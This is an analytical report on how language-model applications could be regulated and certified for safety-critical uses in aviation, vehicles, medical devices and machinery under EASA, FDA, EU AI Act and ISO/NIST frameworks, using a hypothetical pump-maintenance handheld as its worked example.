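EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The rules cover Levels 1 and 2. They apply to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in unlabelled data. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency intends to extend the framework later to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, hybrid systems and generative AI.

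EASA classifies language models as hybrid AI, which mixes several approaches, so learning mostly from unlabelled text does not already qualify them. Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, gives them as an example of hybrid AI in the presentation *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

For the systems it does cover, the proposal also initially restricts how critical a function AI may perform, and it rules out learning during operation. A frozen model like the handheld's would meet the second condition, since any new version would go through a controlled update.

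In June 2026 the agency released draft guidance, Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper. EASA (2026) lists the additions as reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit logic and knowledge) and Level 3. The agency's announcement doesn't mention generative models, but according to the blog post, the 239-page paper covers language models and allows ready-made ones under strict limits on criticality and with careful evaluation of performance. If that reading is right and the final version keeps the provision, a company without the training records could be able to get approval for functions in which an error does little harm.

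EASA's second rule proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists 17 sets of rules that the agency intends to amend, from airworthiness to ground handling. Neither source says that the second proposal will add generative models. As of 10 September 2026, EASA had not published the second proposal or responded to comments on the first, for which the comment period closed in March.

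Developers can apply for certification before the rules are finished. EASA states that it already uses its first two concept papers in certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a single design with unusual features. The applicant must meet these conditions, although the concept papers themselves are not binding.

EASA's 2026 papers don't report an approved aircraft system that contains a language model. At the agency's September conference, language models appeared in a session on research. Ten AI projects also competed there for the audience's votes, including a cockpit assistant that organises information and compares options for the crew, but the competition didn't grant approval for installation. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. This secondhand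 estimate seems pessimistic, because EASA has already written draft rules for Level 2.

### Relying on a tool without checking it

A language model can affect an aircraft without being installed in it. A maintenance company might use one to draft work instructions, and an engineer might use one to find the certification requirements that apply to a part. Xcert AI, a finalist at the September conference, finds such requirements.

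In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA proposes to treat such tools according to how much people rely on them. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it is dependable enough for its job. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that verification, the tool "should be qualified to a level commensurate with the associated risk". The proposal is not binding, and it applies to tools that approved aviation organisations use.

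If a mechanic asks a language model for a torque setting and uses the number unchecked, the model needs qualification. It probably doesn't if a colleague checks the number against the manual first.

The principle is sensible because it concerns how the tool is used, not the technology inside it, but it is harder to apply to a tool that is usually right. A mechanic who asks 50 questions a day and takes two minutes to check each answer spends 100 minutes a day checking, and may stop after a month without an error. The tool would then need qualification, even though its software and official instructions had not changed. An organisation that relies on the exemption should therefore measure how often people check the answers, for example by inserting a few known errors during training exercises. A second language model is also doubtful as an independent check, because it may make the same mistakes.

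The redesigned handheld displays the manual's own wording, but an aviation version would probably still need qualification unless mechanics checked that it showed the right section.

### Road vehicles

In Europe and many other places, a national authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, largely under regulations that countries agree through the United Nations. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the road safety agency NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. All these rules are binding, but ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, on which Feakins and colleagues based their argument about spoken commands, are voluntary documents that a carmaker can use to support its evidence.

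ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that has not malfunctioned. For example, a working camera may miss a pedestrian because of glare. Developers have to test the known conditions that trigger such behaviour, search for unknown ones, and continue until the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to consider foreseeable misuse. A speech recogniser that returns an empty transcript, or a model that takes 105 seconds to answer, may be working as designed, so the standard covers both.

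The standard has no universal pass mark. The carmaker chooses an acceptable rate of harm and calculates how often hazardous behaviour may occur:

R = A / (P₁ × P₂ × P₃)

R is the permitted rate of hazardous behaviour, and A is the acceptable rate of harm. P₁ is the probability that the behaviour occurs where it could cause an accident, P₂ is the probability that the people involved then fail to prevent the accident, and P₃ is the probability that the accident injures someone.

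Suppose a carmaker accepts one injury per 100 million kilometres from misunderstood commands. One misunderstanding in ten occurs where it could cause a crash, drivers fail to correct one in ten of those, and half the crashes injure someone. Then

R = 0.00000001 / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.000002 per kilometre,

or one misunderstanding per 500,000 kilometres. If drivers give one such command every 10 kilometres, the component may misunderstand 1 in 50,000. Supporting that limit with 95% confidence takes about 150,000 test commands without a failure. If drivers come to trust the system and fail to correct half the dangerous errors, the limit becomes 1 in 250,000 and the number of tests rises to about 750,000. The assumption about drivers therefore needs its own evidence.

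ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, deals specifically with AI. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a type of document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It calls for safety requirements for the AI component, control of its data, testing, safety analysis, monitoring after release and an argument that connects the evidence. This approach is close to the York method and suits a pedestrian detector well. The specification contains little on value alignment, so it gives a developer whose model refuses "Stop here please" no measure or pass mark for that failure.

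Drivers can already buy cars with language models in them, though the models usually have no role in controlling the car. When Volkswagen announced in January 2024 that it would add ChatGPT to its voice assistant, it said that ChatGPT would have no access to vehicle data. Approval of such a car does not show that the model is fit for a safety function. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto went further in 2025 with a driver-assistance system that it describes as a vision-language-action model, the same type as SimLingo. A human driver remains responsible for supervising the system, so in EASA's terms it is closer to Level 2 than to Level 3.

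### Medical devices

In the US, the maker of a moderate-risk medical device usually has to show the FDA that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route. High-risk devices need full approval, normally with clinical data. These rules are binding and apply whatever software the device contains.

Whether a product is a medical device depends mainly on its intended use. A general chatbot whose maker doesn't offer it for diagnosis or treatment usually isn't one, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. A 2016 law also exempts some software that advises doctors. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation, which resembles EASA's position on tools.

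In October 2023 the FDA stated that it had not authorised any device powered by a large language model. When its advisers met in November 2025, it had still authorised no generative AI device for mental health. The agency's public list of AI-enabled devices now has more than a thousand entries, but they don't reliably show what kind of model each device uses, so readers can't tell from it whether the FDA has since authorised a language model for another purpose. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper sets no new requirements, so a maker still has to work out with the agency what evidence its device needs. A predetermined change control plan can cover some later updates, but it is poorly suited to replacing the language model.

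In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation is binding, and a notified body assesses every device above the lowest risk class. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally falls into class IIa, or into class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health. At least one product with a language model has passed this assessment. Prof. Valmed, a German assistant that answers doctors' questions from a curated collection of medical documents, received a class IIb certificate in 2025.

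That certificate shows that approval is possible for a narrow use with a controlled set of sources. But notified bodies don't generally publish their assessments, so a competitor can't find out how many answers the company tested, who graded them or what error rate the notified body accepted.

### When the EU AI Act treats a component as high-risk

The AI Act is binding throughout the EU and covers generative models along with other AI. Its most demanding requirements apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI used in robot-assisted surgery as an example. Under Article 6(1), an AI component built into a product is high-risk if it meets both of these conditions:

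- It is a safety component of a product that falls under one of the EU product laws listed in the Act, or it is such a product itself.
- The product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

The Act originally defined a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. If the handheld could open a pressurised valve, it would probably fit the second part of the definition. If a separate interlock always blocked that command, the company could argue that a failure of the handheld endangers nobody. The safety argument for the whole system may therefore affect which legal duties apply. The Commission's guidelines on classification could help, but they were still a draft when the law firm Paul Weiss described them in summer 2026.

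A second list covers uses that are high-risk whatever product they are part of. Most, such as hiring and credit scoring, are unrelated to pumps, but the list includes safety components in the water supply. The same assistant could therefore be high-risk at a waterworks but not in a paint factory.

Industrial pumps are machinery. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act, removed machinery and its AI safety components from the rules that apply directly. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, explain that the Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the separate Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers can rely on standards developed under the AI Act in the meantime. Ståhl and Romani, who write for Europe's trade union confederation, object that a standard can describe how to meet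 a legal duty but can't create one.

They state that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. That is broadly right, though the regulation does require outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether a frozen language model fits this description, because it stops changing before the product ships.

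Aircraft and cars are in another part of the Act's list, so the high-risk requirements don't apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission has to take those requirements into account when it makes rules for each sector. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 partly for this purpose.

### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

In a conformity assessment, a maker shows that a high-risk system meets the requirements for risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The maker also needs a quality management system. For a component in a regulated product, the assessment follows the procedure in that product's law, so the notified body that examines a medical device also examines its AI. For most uses on the second list, including water supply, makers assess their own systems. In either case, the maker signs a declaration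 of conformity and adds the CE mark.

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no numbers. A waterworks assistant that sends 1 wrong command in 1,000 would neither pass nor fail automatically. Its maker would have to justify that error rate given the harm a wrong command could do.

The Act also gives downstream companies some of the missing records. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to provide technical information to companies that build on their models, but this duty doesn't apply to most models released under a free and open-source licence. A pump company that chooses open weights so that it can freeze the model may therefore have no right to the documentation it would get with a closed one. It would still get the public summary of training content that the Act requires from all these developers, but a summary is unlikely to show whether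 the training data included a particular maintenance manual.

### Later deadlines and missing standards

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the stand-alone uses on the second list, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products under the listed safety laws. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers separated the AI amendments from a larger package and hurried them through so that new deadlines would take effect before the first of those dates. The law firm Cooley gives 27 July 2026 as the day they entered into force, less than a week before the rules for stand-alone uses would have applied. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the new dates:

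- 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses on the second list.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the listed safety laws.

Systems on the market before the relevant date have a grace period and generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly. A company that sold a device in early 2028 might put off replacing an outdated language model, because the replacement could bring the device under the full requirements.

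One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Under the Act, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. A harmonised standard is a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, one harmonised standard was available and the others were still in development. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* identifies the available standard as EN 18286:2026, on quality management.

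A quality management standard covers how a company organises its work, including who approves a change and how it handles complaints. It would help the pump company run its update process, but it doesn't specify how many requests to test or how reliable a judge model has to be. Until the standards on subjects such as accuracy and robustness appear, a maker can still comply with the Act, but it has to explain its own methods, without the presumption that they are sufficient.

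The process for writing these standards has also drawn criticism. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Commission was asked in late November to make it more open. Openness matters because a harmonised standard, although voluntary, can in practice largely determine what makers have to prove.

### Should regulators wait?

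The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation. It warned that an AI system may produce a made-up answer, with no warning to the user, when it reaches the limits of its operating domain. It also opposes rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority at the technology's present stage.

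The testing methods in earlier sections can establish a modest failure rate for twelve commands, but nobody can yet show that fewer than one in a million free-text answers contain a dangerous omission. Early approval can also lower the standard for later products. Under its equivalence route, the FDA compares a new device with an older one, so a weak first decision could make the next one easier. Official approval may lead users to check less carefully, and EASA warns that operators can trust a system too much.

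The opposing argument is that people won't wait for an approved assistant. A mechanic without one may photograph the manual and ask a chatbot on a personal phone. The chatbot's maker hasn't claimed it is fit for aircraft maintenance, so no aviation authority has assessed it. The employer doesn't know which version produced the answer and has no log to examine after an accident. Because this use is informal, nobody has good figures on how often it happens, but it requires only a phone and a few seconds.

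Waiting also does harm if the AI would have prevented accidents. The blog post on Issue 03 describes a proposal to recognise this "net safety benefit". A system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure could be catastrophic. The same draft provides for "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside normal work to collect real data. Shadow operations would give developers of a language model representative requests, which are otherwise hard to obtain, provided that nobody acts on the model's answers.

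The disagreement arises partly because delay has different effects in each field. An aircraft maker can't install a system without approval, so delay keeps the system out of aircraft. A machinery maker can keep selling while the Commission prepares its new safeguards, so delay leaves workers with fewer AI-specific protections. Ståhl and Romani give the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. The pilots' argument for withholding approval therefore doesn't support postponing rules for products that are already on sale.

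The risk of driving people to unregulated tools also depends on the function. It is serious for advice, because people can easily use a chatbot instead of an approved assistant. There, a limited approval that requires displayed sources, logs and a fixed model version is probably safer than a refusal that nobody can enforce. The argument is much weaker for systems that act by themselves, since a mechanic can't connect a personal phone to an aircraft's flight controls.

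## What can a certificate for a language-model application attest?

A company can also seek a certificate that no law requires, perhaps because a customer wants one. What the certificate is worth depends on what it covers. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC/TR 17894:2024* (2024), a European technical report on assessing AI, lists products, services, processes, management systems, organisations and persons as possible subjects. For the pump company, three kinds of certificate matter most:

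| What it covers | What it could state | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How the organisation manages AI | The company follows a written procedure for approving new models | How often the handheld sends a wrong command |
| How the product performed in stated tests | The handheld sent no wrong commands in 2,995 test requests | Whether those requests resemble real ones |
| Whether a defined behaviour holds in a defined configuration | With this model file, prompt and chip, at most 1 request in 1,000 results in a wrong command | Anything outside the definition |

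### Certifying the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. According to *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, CEN-CENELEC's draft European edition, the standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses products or services that include AI.

In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which sets extra rules for the bodies that issue these certificates. A checklist from India's accreditation board, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (NABCB, 2026), reproduces many of them. Each certificate must state that it does not authorise labelling of products, processes or services. The certifier's mark may not appear on a product or its packaging. The pump company could print on the box that it has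 a certified management system, but the wording must not imply that the handheld is certified.

These restrictions make sense because two companies with equally good procedures can sell products with very different error rates. Suppose both require a manager to approve the test results before each release, but one allows one wrong command per 100 requests and the other allows one per 100,000. If both follow their procedures, an auditor who checks only the procedures would find no difference.

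Audits are also infrequent compared with use. The certificate runs for three years, with an audit at least once a year, while the 1,000-handheld fleet processes 12.5 million requests in a working year. Certified companies must report major changes to their management system without delay, but replacing a language model under an unchanged procedure may not count as a major change.

A management certificate is still useful as evidence of a company's conduct. It gives a customer some reason to believe that the company records complaints, controls its updates and would notice if a product certificate lapsed.

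### A commercial performance assessment

BSI, the British standards and certification company, sells a test of the product itself. Its *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* describes independent technical testing of a customer's adapted model in realistic use cases against "defined, measurable criteria". It mentions customers' need for evidence of accuracy, relevance, safety and reliability.

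BSI's service description doesn't list the criteria, pass marks, number of tests, grading methods or sample results. BSI may give all of these to its customers, but someone who knows only that a product passed can't tell whether it was tested on 50 requests or 50,000.

BSI also advertises the service by citing its three accreditations as a certifier for ISO/IEC 42001. Those accreditations cover its audits of management systems, so they don't show that an outside body has checked its methods for testing language models. No finite test can support the page's promise to "prove" that an adapted model "can be trusted". A pump company considering such a service should ask for permission to publish the full test report along with the result.

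### Certifying a behaviour

A research proposal by Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, starts from the behaviour that a certificate should cover. It divides applications into three types by what the model's output does:

- In a standalone application, such as a chatbot, a person reads the output. The handheld's free-text answers fit here.
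- In artifact generation, other software uses something that the model has written, such as computer code.
- In decision-making, the model's choice determines what the application does. The handheld's twelve commands fit here.

A certification authority names a property, such as robustness, and specifies which behaviours are compatible with it. Several behaviours may be acceptable. If a technician says "shut it" without naming a valve, the handheld could ask which one, or it could decline and explain why. Each response needs different checks. If the handheld asks, the options it offers should include the right valve, and if it declines, it should send nothing to the controller.

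Bena and colleagues draw these possibilities as a hypergraph, a graph in which a single arrow can join several points to several others. One arrow can therefore show that three checks must all succeed before the next begins. Alternative arrows represent alternative acceptable behaviours, and the result of a check determines which arrow the assessor follows.

The checks collect evidence about four parts of the application's life: the original training, the adaptation to a task, the model's responses to prompts, and the effect of the finished output. An accredited laboratory carries out the process in six steps:

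1. Create an empty record for every check.
2. Choose a starting check that nobody has run yet.
3. Run it, record the evidence and follow the arrow that the result selects. When a route ends or can't continue, return to step 2.
4. Remove the checks that failed or never ran, along with those that depended on them.
5. Look for at least one complete route from the starting checks to the overall verdict.
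6. If there is one, issue a certificate containing the original hypergraph and the routes that succeeded.

Including both hypergraphs lets a reader see which checks are missing from the successful routes. However, step 4 treats a failed check like one that never ran, and the laboratory records failures separately. In the paper's worked example, one check fails and the application still receives a certificate by another route. Certifying it is reasonable if the routes really are alternatives, but a buyer would want to know about the failure.

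### What happened in the experiment

Bena and colleagues tried the scheme on an application that assesses the security of cloud systems. The application uses small programs called probes that each check one thing, such as whether stored data are encrypted. One module chooses the probes, another writes the files needed to run them, and a third explains their results. The researchers applied the scheme themselves, so the experiment shows how it works but not how an independent laboratory would apply it.

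For the module that chooses probes, the property was resilience to order bias, meaning that the choice shouldn't depend on the order of the list. The researchers gave each model the same list in two random orders and measured

bias = 1 − (probes chosen both times / probes chosen each time).

If a model picks ten probes each time and only four appear in both selections, the bias is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The lists had 10 to 100 probes, from which the model chose 3 to 15. The last row below is calculated from these list sizes and shows the average bias if a program chose at random:

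| Model | All lists | Lists of 10 or 25 | Lists of 50 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Mistral Large, 123 billion | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Random choice | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

DeepSeek-R1's selections were barely more consistent than random ones. The order of the list may not be the only cause, because the protocol didn't test a model twice on the same list in the same order. If the models sampled their words at random, some of the differences would have appeared even with the order unchanged.

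The authority also sets the pass mark, which can be lenient. The paper's example certificate records a bias of 0.64 for the Mistral version. A reader who saw only the label "resilience to order bias" would probably assume that this version resists order bias, although its score indicates that it does not.

The explanation module had to produce explanations that non-experts could read. The researchers collected a successful and an unsuccessful result from each of ten probes and asked the module for five explanations of each result. The module would pass if, for every result, at least one of the five explanations met the limit on each of two readability formulas. It failed with all four versions of the prompt. Its sentences were simple enough, but they contained too many unfamiliar words.

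The third module wrote deployment files, which specify how a server runs a probe. A secure file had to limit the probe's privileges, its access to files and the user account it ran under. The researchers requested ten files with each of four prompts. Qwen3-Coder, a newer coding model, wrote ten secure files with every prompt. CodeLlama wrote four secure files with one prompt, one with another and none with the other two. It still passed with both prompts that produced any secure files.

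The reason is that one secure file in ten was enough. If each file had a 10% chance of being secure, the module would pass with a probability of

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

This rule suits an application that generates ten files and has a reliable checker to pick a good one, but it would be dangerous for a handheld device that acts on the model's first output.

Bena and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme is still hard to use, mainly because the authority has to write out all the compatible behaviours by hand. They plan to work on templates, partial automation and the rules that would bind each participant. The hypergraph makes the reasoning behind a certificate easier to inspect, but the evidence is only as strong as the checks and pass marks the authority sets.

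### Standards for testing

Assessors will find few finished standards to cite for those checks. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, published in November 2025 (ISO, 2025), applies an existing series on software testing to AI. Under it, testers are to choose their methods according to the risks. Part 8, which would deal specifically with systems that generate text from a text prompt, is still under development, and an ISO working group has prepared a draft. It would cover quality, including safety, and how to interpret and document results. According to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*, the proposal builds on Singapore's testing kit for language-model applications.

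A separate draft on accuracy, *ISO/IEC DIS 23282:2026* (DIN, 2026), covers how to evaluate systems that process human language. The table of contents from DIN, the German standards body, lists speech recognition, recognition of a user's intent, question answering and systems with several components, which together cover most of the handheld's functions. It also lists requirements for test data and methods for human grading. The stated scope is how to choose, carry out and interpret measurements. It includes no required level of accuracy, so the company would still have to justify its limit of 1 in 1,000.

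ISO/IEC 42007 will provide a general framework for people who design certification schemes. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) gives 3 November 2026 as the end of public comment on the draft.

### NIST's guidance

In the US, NIST has concentrated on how to run and report evaluations. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on draft AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for benchmark tests of language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy.

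A companion report on the statistics, AI 800-3 by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (February 2026), separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its "generalized accuracy" on the wider set of questions they represent. At a temperature of zero, the handheld would normally give the same answers to 3,000 recorded requests every time, so the company can know its accuracy on them exactly, but its accuracy on next year's requests is still uncertain. The report estimates that uncertainty with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty, and NIST illustrates the method with 22 language models and three benchmarks. A certificate that quotes an accuracy should state whether it applies to the benchmark questions alone or to the wider set.

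General benchmarks rarely fit a product like the handheld. In August, NIST (2026) released draft AI 200-2, a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. An assessor could do the same for the handheld by keeping its test recordings secret.

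*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that an international network of AI institutes has completed its first guide to good practice. But the guide (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results, and a certificate depends on both.

### A certificate for the handheld

An informative certificate needs a precise description of the thing it covers. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 26741*, a proposal for an international standard, attributes inconsistent descriptions of AI systems to the lack of a common framework and says they make assessments hard to compare. It would require entries such as the system's boundaries, purpose and operating context. For the handheld's commands, a certificate could read as follows, with invented results:

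| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The handheld's model, chip and operating-system version; checksums of the 4-bit weights, prompt template, command grammar and manual; the runtime software's version and settings; temperature zero |
| Operating domain | Trained technicians speaking English, the listed pumps, and background noise of up to 85 decibels |
| Property | The assistant sends the controller only commands and targets that the technician requested |
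| Test distribution | 2,995 requests drawn at random from about 600,000 that 200 technicians made at 60 sites in a three-month trial |
| Oracle | The command that three experienced technicians agreed on, without seeing the assistant's output |
| Bound | No wrong commands on the first attempt at the test, so at most 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence; 60 requests unanswered, so at most 2.5% with 95% confidence |
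| Exclusions | Free-text answers, planted instructions, and whether a requested command is safe |
| Expiry | 12 months after the tests |
| Void if | Any part of the configuration changes; more than 15% of requests come from beside a running pump, compared with 10% in the trial; or a later random sample of 3,000 requests contains seven or more wrong commands |

The test distribution needs this much detail because the bound strictly applies only to requests like those in the trial. Even if the 200 technicians were a random sample, there would be a 13% chance that none of them had an accent found in 1 technician in 100.

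The expiry date limits how long the company can rely on old data about how people use the product. Twelve months is a judgement, and a company that sampled its logs every week could argue for longer. The limit of seven wrong commands is less arbitrary. An assistant with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would reach it by chance about 3% of the time, while one whose error rate had tripled would reach it about 79% of the time.

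The certificate should also give separate bounds for the commands that can injure someone, because the overall bound would allow 12,500 wrong commands a year across the fleet.

### Who assesses, and who answers for the model

Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management or carry out their internal audits. These rules cover the certification of management systems, and a laboratory that sells product tests may follow different rules. Even a laboratory that gives no advice depends on fees from the companies it tests.

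Independence also requires disclosing failed attempts. A company whose handheld fails could reword the prompt and try other laboratories until the device passes by chance. The words "first attempt" in the example are credible only if laboratories share a register of attempts. The rules that NABCB reproduces make most information about a client confidential, and similar rules for product tests would keep failures private.

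An assessor can count wrong commands without opening the model file, but needs the file to confirm the checksum and read the exact probability of each command. Under ISO/IEC 42006, if a certifier can't carry out a management audit properly without seeing secret material, the audit can't take place until the client grants access. A product assessor could sensibly adopt the same rule. But access is useful only with good tests, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An assessor who has the weights but tests them on made-up requests will learn little about how the model handles requests from real technicians.

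The upstream developer's training records are usually unavailable. Bena and colleagues would leave secret training out of the assessment or judge it from documents alone. This matters little for the handheld's failure rate, because the trial requests are new and the tests cover the finished product. But only the upstream developer can support a claim about the training itself, such as that the data contained no private records. If the developer hasn't done so, a certificate for the handheld should list that claim as an exclusion.

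Responsibility can be divided in the same way. The pump company is responsible for the claim about its product, including its choice of model. The assessor is responsible for running the tests as described. The upstream developer is responsible for what it has stated about the model, which may be very little if the weights are freely published. The developer of such weights may not know which companies use them, so the pump company has to watch for reports of serious flaws itself and tell the assessor.
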